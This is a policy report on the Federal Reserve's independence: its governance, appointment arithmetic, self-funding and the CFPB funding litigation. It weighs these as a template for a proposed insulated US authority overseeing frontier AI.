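# Federal Reserve independence as a model for an insulated AI authority

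## What is the Federal Reserve's independence, and why consider it for AI?

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. It sets short-term interest rates, supervises banks, and lends to them when they run short of cash. Congress created it by statute in 1913 and could change or abolish it the same way. The Fed is called independent because, as long as the statute stands, it raises or lowers interest rates without asking the president or Congress, even when both dislike the result.

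In 2026 members of Congress, AI companies and Trump administration officials proposed plans for federal oversight of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. Some of them wanted the overseer to have some independence from the White House, and the Fed is the obvious American precedent. In this report, an "AI authority" is a US agency with power to test frontier systems, set conditions on them, or delay their training or release. No such agency exists as of December 2026. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court changed what kind of agency Congress could lawfully create. It ruled that the president may dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies at will, but that the Fed's governors may keep their protection from such dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed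 as the only exception so far.

### What the Fed does

The Fed's most publicized job is setting interest rates, which economists call monetary policy. When the Fed lowers rates, loans get cheaper, households and firms spend more, and employers hire. If spending then exceeds what the economy can produce, prices rise. Higher rates slow both inflation and hiring.

Supervision, which is less visible, is continuous oversight of a firm by officials who see its confidential information and can demand changes. The Fed directly supervises nearly 3,800 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) and 700 state-chartered banks, according to Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025), and it shares parts of this work with other agencies, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Fed also lends against collateral to sound banks that could run out of cash because too many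 depositors want their money in the same week. In an emergency it can lend more widely, as it did to corporations and municipalities during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Fed is more independent in some of these jobs than in others. Nobody outside the Fed can overrule its interest rate decisions without passing a law. But its emergency lending requires approval from the Treasury secretary, who works for the president. Congress can also overturn some of the Fed's banking rules under the Congressional Review Act, which exempts rules on monetary policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026), the Fed's regulatory policy has tended to follow political shifts, and the link between independence and good results is less clear in regulation because regulation always involves political trade-offs.

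Testing a company's AI systems, reading its confidential reports and ordering changes looks much more like bank supervision than like setting interest rates. This complicates the comparison between the Fed and an AI authority, because the Fed is less independent in supervising banks than in setting rates, and the case for its independence in supervision is weaker.

### Who decides

Three bodies make up the Federal Reserve System. The Board of Governors, in Washington, has seven members, who are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate for staggered fourteen-year terms. One member also serves as chair, for four years at a time. Kevin Warsh succeeded Jerome Powell as chair in 2026.

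The Board oversees twelve Reserve Banks, in cities from Boston to San Francisco. They do much of the operating work, including examining banks, lending to them, and providing them with financial services. Each Reserve Bank is legally a private corporation, and the commercial banks in its district own its stock. Its nine directors come from the private sector and choose its president for a five-year term, subject to the Board's approval. The president of the United States has no direct role in the choice.

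The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets monetary policy. According to Federal Reserve History's *The Fed's Structure*, its voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who rotate each year. When every seat is full, presidential appointees hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. The other five belong to Reserve Bank presidents, who are not chosen by elected officials.

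The Fed's structure is a compromise between central and regional power and between public and private control, and someone starting from scratch probably wouldn't choose it. Congress struck the compromise in 1913 and reworked it in 1933 and 1935. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown argues that practice has since moved far from this design. *Restoring the Promise of Federal Reserve Governance*, the Mercatus Center's summary of his study, reports that chairs such as Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan came to dominate a system meant to be run by committees. It also reports that 69 percent of Reserve Bank presidents were former Fed employees, which casts doubt on how well they represent their regions. If he is right, copying the Fed's statute word for word would not reproduce the Fed as it now works.

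### Goals and means

Congress sets the Fed's goals, which since 1977 have been maximum employment and stable prices, and the Fed chooses the interest rate that it thinks will achieve them. Economists say the Fed has instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue its goals, but mostly lacks goal independence, the freedom to choose the goals themselves. The distinction is a little blurred because the law puts no number on "stable prices" and does not rank the two goals, so when they conflict the FOMC has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

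Much of the democratic case for the Fed rests on this division. In a 2010 speech quoted by Brookings, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, argued that the government should set the goals of policy and that the central bank must regularly show the public that it is pursuing them. According to the Federal Reserve, its chair testifies before Congress, and its Board sends Congress a monetary policy report twice a year and publishes audited accounts and the minutes of FOMC meetings. However, legal restrictions effectively keep the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, from judging whether an interest rate decision made economic sense.

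An AI authority would need the same division of labor, with Congress setting the goal and the authority deciding how to pursue it. Congress has not enacted a goal for frontier AI comparable to "stable prices", and it is hard to say what published figure outsiders could use, as they use the inflation rate for the Fed, to judge whether the authority was doing its job.

### Why politicians gave up the interest rate

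Lower interest rates reduce unemployment faster than they raise prices, so a government with an election next year is tempted to push for lower rates now, benefit from the extra hiring during the election, and deal with the inflation later. Workers and lenders anticipate this and build the expected inflation into wages and loans, which makes inflation harder to stop. Central bankers who do not face the voters can raise rates even when doing so is unpopular. If the public believes they will, inflation expectations stay low and inflation is easier to control. Economists formalize this argument as the problem of time inconsistency, in which the best policy to promise is no longer the best one to carry out once people have relied on the promise.

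Brookings says academic research supports central bank independence, since economies with independent central banks tend to have lower and steadier inflation. This is a correlation, though, and countries whose voters already hate inflation may be the ones that set up independent central banks. The San Francisco Fed's *How is the Federal Reserve structured?* gives an older and simpler reason for independence, that the people who control the money supply should not also decide what the government spends.

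Neither version depends on the idea that experts know best. The Congressional Research Service says that technocrats may or may not make better decisions than politicians, and that the economic argument assumes only that people out of reach of short-term politics have different incentives. This matters for AI because people often think the subject is too technical to leave to elected officials. A lack of expertise alone would not justify insulating an agency, since a president can hire experts into an ordinary department and still fire the person who runs it.

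### What holds the independence in place

Two of the four things that protect the Fed from a president who wants lower rates are its governors' job security and its funding. By law, governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause", which means for a sufficient reason and not over a policy disagreement. Cabinet members, by contrast, can be dismissed for any reason. The Fed funds itself mainly with interest on the government securities it holds and gives what is left over to the Treasury, so it does not depend on the money that Congress appropriates for most agencies, usually each year.

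Custom has also protected the Fed. Presidents have complained about it and sometimes leaned on it, but according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), none had tried to fire a governor in its 111-year history until President Trump announced the dismissal of Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025. (She was still in office in mid-November 2026, when her lawyers said that she would not attend a December hearing on a second attempt to remove her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).) The last protection is market discipline. If lenders come to believe that the president controls interest rates, they will expect more inflation and charge the government more to borrow.

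Congress could pass a statute that gives an AI authority a separate income and gives its leaders long terms and, if the courts allow it, protection from removal. But the Fed is also protected by a century of custom, which Congress cannot legislate, and by the bond market, which can react badly to political interference. It is unclear who would provide the bond market's check for an AI authority.

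### What an AI authority would decide

The mildest power on the list is to require that officials or approved outsiders test a new system before a company releases it. They might test, for example, whether it can break into computer networks. A stronger power is to delay the release until the company has fixed the problems found in testing. The strongest is to halt a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new system, before anyone knows exactly what the system will be able to do.

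Bills before Congress contain parts of this idea. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from the same month, would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain a way to shut them down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, so the bill would create real power over AI with very little insulation.

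Other plans put more weight on distance from politics. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under a government agency's oversight. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), a private individual's draft with no official standing, proposes a self-funding commission of seven members with fourteen-year terms, both numbers taken from the Fed.

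The government has something much smaller today, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that works on AI testing and standards. Congress has not formally authorized the office, so the commerce secretary could rename it without a vote. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* recounts that the Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute and that the next commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and dropped the word "safety".

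### Why restraint needs a commitment

If an administration promises that American companies will not release AI systems above some level of danger until they pass certain tests, it can later drop the promise, and the next administration can do so on its first day. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration lifted export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, ending a standoff that *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as having shaken AI politics in Washington and abroad. Company leaders had complained that the government's moves to slow releases were ad hoc. By mid-September, several of the same leaders were calling for a slower pace, while the president was dismissing the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax.

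A company that expects a rule to last can plan around it, and can hold back a dangerous system knowing that its rivals must do the same. If it expects the rule to lapse in two years, it has reason to comply only formally, keep the system ready, and lobby. A foreign government that Washington asks to restrain its own developers in return for American restraint faces a similar choice, and may have more to lose if it guesses wrong. Both have reason to trust the promise less the more likely it is that someone in Washington will break it. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how much Beijing or any particular company trusts what an American administration says about AI.

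Congress has applied the same reasoning to money since before the Constitution. According to the Supreme Court, the Continental Congress printed so much currency to pay for the Revolutionary War that the notes became nearly worthless. A promise to print less would have been hard to believe from the body that had just printed too much. So Congress decided "to tie its own hands", as Chief Justice John Roberts put it, and gave the power to create money to a separate Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders.

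Insulating an AI authority from the president would not be enough to ensure restraint, because insulation determines only who makes the decisions. The Fed's independence protects a rate cut as much as a rate rise, and a permissive AI authority would be just as hard for a president to overrule as a strict one. The Fed's insulation makes its promise of low inflation believable because Congress also told it to keep prices stable. An AI authority's promise of restraint would be believable only if Congress had first written restraint into its mandate, and a later Congress could still remove it.

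## How far do long terms and appointment rules limit a president?

A president who cannot order the Fed to cut interest rates can still try to appoint people who want to cut them. The law limits this by spreading appointments to the Board of Governors over fourteen years and by leaving five of the FOMC's twelve votes to people the president does not choose. If governors served their full terms, a president would need most of two terms to appoint a majority of the Board, but governors leave early, so one term is usually enough.

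### The rules for governors

The seven governors' terms are staggered so that one ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. Under the Federal Reserve Act, someone who fills a seat nine years into its 14-year term serves only the remaining five. The president may then reappoint that governor to a full term, but nobody who has served a full term can have another. A governor whose term has ended stays in office until a successor takes over. The president cannot install an acting governor in the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026).

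The Senate must confirm every governor, and senators have resisted nominees of both parties. Peter Conti-Brown recounts in a paper for the Mercatus Center that in 2008 they confirmed only one of George W. Bush's three nominees, apparently to keep seats open for the next president. Republicans later blocked Barack Obama's nominee Peter Diamond, an economist who won the Nobel Prize while he waited. They relied partly on a rule that no two governors may come from the same Reserve Bank district. Herman Cain and Stephen Moore, whom President Trump wanted to nominate in 2019, withdrew after members of his party objected. But the law does not require partisan balance, so a president with a friendly Senate can fill every vacancy with allies.

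The president also picks one governor to serve a four-year term as chair, which requires a separate Senate vote. The terms as chair and governor run separately, so a former chair can remain on the Board as an ordinary governor and deny the president a seat to fill. Marriner Eccles did this from 1948 to 1951. Jerome Powell, whose term as governor runs until January 2028, did the same when Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair in May 2026.

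### How Congress arrived at them

The Board of 1913 was much closer to the president. The Treasury secretary chaired it, and the comptroller of the currency, who regulates national banks, had a seat alongside five appointed members. Richardson and Wilcox (2024), in *Federal Reserve Independence and Congressional Intent*, report that Carter Glass, who helped write the 1913 Act and later chaired the Board as Treasury secretary, thought he had too much influence in that job.

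The original Act let the president remove appointed members only "for cause". In 1933 Congress lengthened their terms from ten to twelve years, according to GovInfo, the government's online archive of laws. The same act deleted the words "for cause", and hardly anyone noticed. Two years later, Glass told a Senate hearing, "I must have been asleep when that was eliminated from the act."

That hearing was about a plan from Eccles, then the head of the Board, to put monetary policy under the president's control. Board members would serve at the president's pleasure, and the Reserve Banks would only give advice. Eccles argued that an administration has to deal with the country's economic problems and cannot do so without control of money. He also thought that legal protection would make little difference, because no qualified person would stay on the Board once the president wanted someone else.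 (Lisa Cook, who sued to keep her seat in 2025, is a counterexample.)

The House passed the Eccles plan with few changes. The Senate called 60 witnesses, and almost all of them objected to presidential control, including Franklin Roosevelt's Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, who wanted members to be removable only by impeachment. The senators took the Treasury secretary and the comptroller off the Board, raised the number of appointed members from six to seven, lengthened their terms to fourteen years, and restored the rule that a president could remove them only "for cause". They also gave Reserve Bank presidents five votes on the FOMC. To reconcile the two bills, House leaders sent three negotiators, two of them prominent critics of the plan, and the Senate's version became the Banking Act of 1935.

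Richardson and Wilcox (2025), in *How Congress Designed the Federal Reserve to Be Independent of Presidential Control*, conclude that Congress chose the Fed's long terms and appointment rules so that no single president could appoint a majority of the FOMC, provided governors served their full terms. They treat the 1935 Act as the main source of the Fed's independence, ahead of the better-known 1951 agreement in which the Treasury stopped dictating interest rates.

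The new rules did not limit the president who signed them. The Act ended every existing appointment on 1 February 1936, and Roosevelt filled all seven seats that year. Unless Congress arranged otherwise, the president in office when an AI authority was created would also choose every member, and the staggered terms would limit only later presidents.

### How many seats a president fills

If every governor served a full term, one of the Board's seven seats would open every two years, and a president would fill two in four years. The first would open about a year after the inauguration. The fourth, which would give the president's appointees a majority, would open just over seven years after the inauguration, so a two-term president would have that majority for less than a year.

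When governors leave early, the number of appointments depends on how long they actually stay. Seven seats over four years make 28 years of service to fill, so the expected number of appointments is:

appointments in four years = 7 × 4 ÷ average tenure in years

| Average tenure | Appointments in four years |
|---|---|
| 14 years (everyone serves a full term) | 2 |
| 7 years | 4 |
| 6.8 years (actual average since 1936) | 4.1 |
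| 5.9 years (governors who left from 2000 to May 2026) | 4.7 |
| 5.5 years | 5.1 |

The 6.8-year average comes from a Congressional Research Service report. The 5.9-year figure is the average of the 24 periods of service in that report that ended between 2000 and May 2026. It excludes sitting governors such as Powell, who had just passed fourteen years, so it may exaggerate how much tenure has shortened. The median since 1936 is 5.2 years, but the formula requires the mean because the few governors who stay for twenty years reduce turnover considerably.

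A president can therefore expect to appoint a majority of the Board in a single term. Trump in his first term and Joe Biden each appointed four governors, while George H. W. Bush appointed three. Jimmy Carter appointed six, five of whom were on the Board when he left office. Turnover was fastest under Gerald Ford, who took office in August 1974. By June 1976 his appointees held five of the seven seats.

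Governors leave early for several reasons. Most are appointed to finish someone else's term, so they never have the full fourteen years to serve. The Bipartisan Policy Center adds that many are professors whose universities will hold their jobs for only two or three years. Another reason is pay. Conti-Brown found that in 2019 governors earned just under $200,000, while Reserve Bank presidents averaged more than $406,000. In 1930 the head of the Board, Roy Young, resigned to run the Boston Fed because it paid better. By law, governors who leave before their term ends may not work for a member bank for two years, but that is a weak reason to stay given these salaries.

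Lumiere's draft for an AI commission copies the Fed's seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so the same arithmetic would apply. Members might well leave sooner than Fed governors do if AI companies offered them several times their government salary, and each president would then make more than four appointments per term.

Early departures also leave seats empty while the president and the Senate argue over replacements. In 2018 the Board had four vacancies, which left three governors to vote alongside five Reserve Bank presidents. Conti-Brown calculates that governors outnumbered the voting Reserve Bank presidents more than half the time under every president from Harry Truman to George W. Bush, but less than 30 percent of the time under Obama.

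### The five votes the president does not appoint

A president who has appointed four loyal governors controls the Board but not interest rates. A majority of the full FOMC takes seven of the twelve votes, so those four governors would need three more from the other governors and the Reserve Bank presidents. An AI authority modeled only on the Board of Governors would have no equivalent of the Reserve Bank presidents, so four appointments would be enough to control its decisions.

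Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. The district's commercial banks elect six, three of them bankers and three from outside banking, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. Since 2010 only the six who are not bankers may choose the Reserve Bank's president. Conti-Brown complains that the public knows very little about how the Board uses its power to approve or reject the directors' choice. The Board's role has sometimes gone well beyond a veto. When Paul Volcker became president of the New York Fed, the first call came from Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chair, who told him, "I need you with me on the FOMC."

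This power gives a president an indirect route to the other five votes. According to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*, the five-year terms of all twelve Reserve Bank presidents, unlike those of governors, end together, at the end of February in years ending in one or six. Every five years, then, four governors could refuse to reappoint any or all of the Reserve Bank presidents without giving a reason. The Board last voted in December 2025, when all seven governors agreed to renew eleven of the twelve. The twelfth, Raphael Bostic of Atlanta, had already decided to leave.

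The Board may be able to remove Reserve Bank presidents before their terms end. Wilcox (2026), in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have "For Cause" Protection?*, points to section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Board suspend or remove any officer or director of a Reserve Bank as long as it communicates the cause in writing. In his scenario, a U.S. president would nominate only governors willing to dismiss Reserve Bank presidents who resist lower rates, and would wait until those governors formed a majority of four. The Reserve Banks' directors would then choose the replacements, but the Board could reject any candidate. Since section 11(f) also covers directors, the Board might remove them as well.

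Whether this would be legal depends on what "cause" means in section 11(f). The Department of Justice's *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019) found the existing procedures constitutional, and Brookings reports that it read them as letting the Board dismiss a Reserve Bank president at will. The Board has never removed a Reserve Bank president, so no court has ruled on the question.

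The drafting history is ambiguous. Wilcox found that the first bill of 1913 allowed removal only for "incompetency, dereliction of duty, fraud, or deceit", and that the House then added a right to a hearing and required the president's approval. The Senate removed these limits but kept the word "cause". Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress wrote "at pleasure" when it meant that an official could be dismissed freely. Wilcox suspects that the senators may have meant to give Reserve Bank presidents a status somewhere between the House's limits and dismissal at pleasure. He calls his research preliminary.

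He does not think the danger is imminent. When he wrote in May 2026, no sitting governor had endorsed such removals. The governors who voted for the December renewals included three Trump appointees, one of whom, Stephen Miran, had argued for the sharp rate cuts the president wanted. But Powell was worried enough to raise the subject himself at a press conference in April 2026. He said that if the Board dismissed Reserve Bank presidents for disagreeing about interest rates, it would be "the beginning of the end" for independent monetary policy.

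Wilcox's argument weakens a claim he and Richardson made a year earlier, that only an act of Congress or a Supreme Court ruling could fundamentally strengthen the president's influence over monetary policy. Four willing governors might do this under the existing statute by dismissing Reserve Bank presidents. The dismissed bank presidents would presumably sue, so the courts could still decide the outcome.

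### Proposals to change the terms

Miran proposed rewriting these rules before he joined the Board. In *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, Katz and Miran (2024) argue that fourteen-year terms make governors more political. Since nearly all governors resign early, they can time their departure so that a president they like picks the successor, or make decisions with their next job in an administration in mind. Katz and Miran also object that Fed officials who misjudged the inflation of 2021 and 2022 faced no consequences.

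They write that only two governors have ever served a full term. The Congressional Research Service's dates suggest at least three did: William McChesney Martin, George Mitchell and Alan Greenspan all left about fourteen years after a reappointment, as their terms ran out. This hardly affects their argument, since three is also very few.

Under Katz and Miran's plan, governors and Reserve Bank presidents would each serve a single eight-year term, and the president could dismiss any of them at will. To balance this, state governors would choose the Reserve Banks' directors, and all twelve Reserve Bank presidents would vote at every FOMC meeting. If a president replaced the entire Board, the president's appointees would have seven of the nineteen votes and need three more for a majority. Katz and Miran argue that this would protect monetary policy better than current law, under which they saw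 a significant chance that the Supreme Court would let a president dismiss the whole Board. In June 2026 the Court allowed the governors to keep their protection from dismissal at will, which removes much of the reason for giving it up.

Another problem with the plan is that the president could dismiss the people who cast the twelve Reserve Bank votes, which are supposed to restrain the president. Directors chosen by state governors would name the replacements, but the Board would still have to approve them, and by then the president could have replaced the Board too. Katz and Miran would apply the power of dismissal to each seat only when a new person took it, which would delay the problem but not solve it.

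Conti-Brown also wants shorter terms for governors, but he hopes they would then stay longer. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, he argues that a shorter commitment would make the job easier to accept and leave fewer seats empty. He would also raise governors' pay. If governors served eight years each, a president would make 3.5 appointments in four years, fewer than the 4.1 implied by the actual average of 6.8 years. Any term longer than that average would slow turnover if everyone served it in full, but it is hard to predict whether they would. Half of all governors since 1936 have served 5.2 years or less, partly because they inherited short terms and partly because they chose to leave.

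The larger disagreement is about who should hold power within the Fed. Defenders of the current design, whom Conti-Brown quotes, say that dividing power between Washington and the regions keeps any one group from controlling the country's money. Katz and Miran would shift votes toward the Reserve Banks. Conti-Brown would strengthen the Board, because its members are the only FOMC members whom elected officials choose, and would have Reserve Bank presidents attend FOMC meetings as observers in the years when they cannot vote. A stronger Board would make the Fed more accountable to the public, but it would also give a president who wanted to set interest rates more power to do so through four Board appointments.

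## How does the Fed pay for itself, and what happened when another agency copied it?

Congress can pressure most agencies without replacing anyone by cutting their budgets. It can't easily do this to the Fed, which covers its costs with interest on securities it owns. The president does not review the Board's budget, according to *Financing Vehicles and the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve*, a chapter of the U.S. federal budget.

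In 2010 Congress tried to give a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the same advantage by letting it draw on the Fed's income. In 2025 the bureau's acting director refused to request the money.

### Where the Fed's money comes from

The Fed creates the money it invests. When it buys a government bond, it pays by adding the price to the account that the seller's bank holds at the Fed. It then collects interest on the bond and pays the bank interest on its balance. Banknotes are also a debt of the Fed, but it pays no interest on them. At the end of June 2026, the Fed held $4.6 trillion in Treasury securities and $2.0 trillion in mortgage-backed securities, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Its debts included $2.9 trillion in bank deposits and $2.4 trillion in banknotes.

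The Fed can profit even when it pays a higher interest rate than it earns, because it pays no interest on banknotes. In the first half of 2026 it earned an average of 2.8 percent on its Treasury securities, paid 3.5 percent on its short-term borrowing, and made $14.1 billion. It pays a dividend from its profit to the commercial banks that own the Reserve Banks' stock, and by law it gives almost all the rest to the Treasury. It returned $109 billion in 2021 and $76 billion in 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Fed reports narrowing US$19.6 billion loss for operations in 2025* (2026). The Fed's operating expenses, by comparison, were $5.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

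### Why losses did not send the Fed to Congress

During the COVID-19 pandemic the Fed bought so many bonds that its assets almost doubled, to $8.9 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*. Most of these bonds paid low, fixed rates. When the Fed raised short-term rates in 2022 to fight inflation, it immediately had to pay banks more on their deposits, while its income from the bonds hardly changed. The short-term rate peaked at 5.25 to 5.5 percent, according to Kitco's *US Fed's loss narrows sharply to $19.6 billion in 2025* (2026). The Fed lost $114.6 billion in 2023, and its losses then shrank as it cut rates.

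| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest earned | 158.8 | 155.3 | 84.8 |
| Interest paid | 226.8 | 167.4 | 65.4 |
| Other costs, less other income | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Profit or loss | −77.6 | −18.7 | +14.1 |

The annual figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Operating Losses Down in 2025 as Interest Expenses Fell* (2026), and the half-year figures come from the Fed's unaudited accounts. The third row is the difference between the other two.

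In the fall of 2022 the Reserve Banks began suspending their payments to the Treasury and recording their accumulated losses as what the Fed calls a deferred asset. This is the amount of future profit that the Fed will keep before it resumes paying the Treasury, not money that anyone owes it. If the Fed lost $10 billion in one year and then earned $4 billion a year, it would keep its profits for two and a half years.

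Each Reserve Bank accounts for its losses separately, so those with none left to recover are already paying the Treasury again. In the first half of 2026 they sent it $5.2 billion, while the others used $8.0 billion to reduce the deferred asset to $235.5 billion. At that pace the Fed would need almost fifteen years to clear it, although the second quarter was far more profitable than the first.

An ordinary company with $48 billion of capital and $235 billion of accumulated losses would be insolvent. The Fed can keep operating because its debts are in dollars, which it can create. It covers a loss by adding new money to banks' accounts, so it never had to ask Congress for money. According to the Federal Reserve's *Balance Sheet Developments* (2026), the losses do not affect its ability to conduct monetary policy or meet its obligations. The Fed has an interest in saying so, but it also acted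 accordingly, keeping rates above 5 percent for more than a year while its losses were largest. If it had needed Congress to cover a $114.6 billion loss, it would have had a reason to cut rates sooner.

The losses did cost taxpayers something, since the Treasury had to borrow more to replace the Fed's payments. But the Fed has the unusual ability to create money to cover its losses. An AI authority could have its own income, such as fees, but it could not create money, so in a bad year it would have to use up its savings, cut staff, or ask Congress for money.

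### What Congress can still take

The Fed keeps its income only because Congress lets it. The law caps the combined surplus of the twelve Reserve Banks at $6.785 billion. Congress first set a cap in 2015, at $10 billion, and used the roughly $19 billion above it to help pay for highways. The 2015 law also cut the dividend large banks receive on their Reserve Bank stock. Congress has lowered the cap several times since.

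Congress could put the Fed on an annual budget. It could also withdraw the Fed's permission to pay interest on the deposits banks hold with it, which is now the Fed's main tool for controlling short-term rates. Either step would require a new law, which would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

Hearings and audits do not require a new law. They can embarrass the Fed over the cost of a building or the size of its losses, but they do not let a committee withhold funding over a rate increase it dislikes.

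Congress can also order the Fed to spend its income on something else, as it did when it created the CFPB.

### An agency with a claim on the Fed's income

Congress set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, to oversee how banks, lenders, credit card companies and debt collectors treat their customers. In Federal News Network's *A court decision has strengthened the CFPB's footing* (2026), the banking lawyer Alan Kaplinsky explains that the bureau's supporters expected Republicans to attack it whenever it needed money, so they arranged for the Fed to fund it.

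The bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Fed has to transfer it, up to a limit originally set at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The director served a five-year term, and the president could dismiss him only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On paper, the bureau was protected much as the Fed is, with separate funding and a leader the president could not fire over policy.

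But the bureau differed from the Fed in two important ways. It was led by one director rather than seven governors, so a single appointment could change its whole leadership. It also had no income of its own. It had a right to some of the Fed's income, but only the director could exercise that right.

The second weakness appeared as early as January 2018. The first director, Richard Cordray, had resigned, and President Trump had named his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, acting director. Mulvaney asked the Fed for zero dollars that quarter and said the bureau could operate on its reserve of $177 million. The law still protected directors from dismissal, but that protection didn't matter once the job was vacant.

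### How the director lost his protection

The removal rule reached the Supreme Court because the bureau had demanded documents from Seila Law, a California law firm that helped people with debts. The firm refused and argued that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court agreed, five to four.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. The Court had earlier allowed an exception for expert commissions with several members, but Roberts declined to extend it to a single director with wide powers and no colleagues to restrain him. He added that some presidents might never appoint a director, because the term was five years. He also counted the bureau's funding against it, because Congress had prevented the president from influencing the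 bureau by proposing or vetoing its budget, as he can with most agencies.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the Constitution leaves the design of agencies largely to Congress. She also thought Roberts had the comparison with commissions backwards, because a president can supervise one director more easily than a group.

Roberts's point about funding matters to anyone who wants to give an AI authority several protections at once. He reasoned that the bureau's separate income made its removal protection harder to defend. Congress may have thought the two protections would reinforce each other, but the Court saw a combined loss of presidential control.

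The Court struck down only the removal rule and left the bureau and its funding in place. Joe Biden was the first president to benefit, when Trump's appointee, Kathleen Kraninger, resigned at Biden's request on the day he took office in January 2021. Trump fired Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *Paoletta steps into temporary role of acting CFPB director*, 2026), and soon made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting director as well.

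### Permanent funding and a smaller cap

Trade groups for payday lenders, seeking to overturn one of the bureau's rules, argued that its funding violated the Constitution's requirement that money leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court upheld the funding in May 2024 by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending for stated purposes, even if it sets no yearly amount and never expires. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that this let Congress give away its control over an agency's spending.

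Congress could therefore give an AI authority permanent funding that doesn't require a yearly vote. But a later Congress could still reduce it. In July 2025, Congress lowered the bureau's cap from 12 to 6.5 percent of the Fed's 2009 expenses, or from about $823 million a year to about $446 million. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that out of order in a budget bill. The lower cap was part of a much larger tax and spending law, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate and passed there on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

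### The argument that the Fed had nothing to give

The cut left the bureau with enough money to operate, but Vought did not want to use it. The administration halted work across the bureau and tried to lay off about 90 percent of its staff, according to *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026), a press release from the Attorney General of Oregon, one of the states that later sued him. In February 2025 Vought told the Fed that the bureau had enough in reserve and needed no new money for April to June. The Fed recorded $245 million for the bureau in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing in the second. The full-year total was also $245 million, according to Wolf Street's *Fed's Operating Losses Declined to $19 Billion in 2025*.

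In November 2025 the administration found a legal reason for the bureau to stop requesting money from the Fed altogether. Under Dodd-Frank, the bureau's money comes from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that "earnings" meant profits. The Fed had been losing money since September 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings for the bureau to lawfully request. Orrick (2025) reports that the bureau had previously held it could draw on the Fed's revenues. The bureau's announcement described the new opinion as binding on it (CFPB 2025). Under the opinion, the bureau would have to ask Congress for an appropriation, which its funding arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary.

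Reading "earnings" as profits has serious defenders. Kaplinsky says that most people, himself included, had understood the word that way. *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) adds that Congress knew how to write a broader rule. In the same act, Congress funded another new office, the Office of Financial Research, through charges on financial firms. But it limited the bureau to a share of the Fed's earnings, so perhaps it accepted the risk that there would be none.

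Three federal judges rejected this argument within nine months. Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington was already hearing a suit by the bureau's employees against the layoffs. On 30 December 2025 she held that "combined earnings" meant everything the Fed takes in before expenses. She wrote that the statute had not changed and that the Fed was still willing to pay. She called the new theory "an unsupported and transparent attempt to starve the CFPB of funding" (ABA Banking Journal, *Court rules that administration must request CFPB funding*, 2026).

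Judge Edward Davila in California agreed with her on 13 March 2026, in a case brought by the nonprofit Rise Economy and others. He permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion, according to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026). By Kaplinsky's account, Davila accepted that "earnings" has several meanings but read it as revenue because he doubted that Congress wanted the bureau's budget to depend on whether the Fed made a profit.

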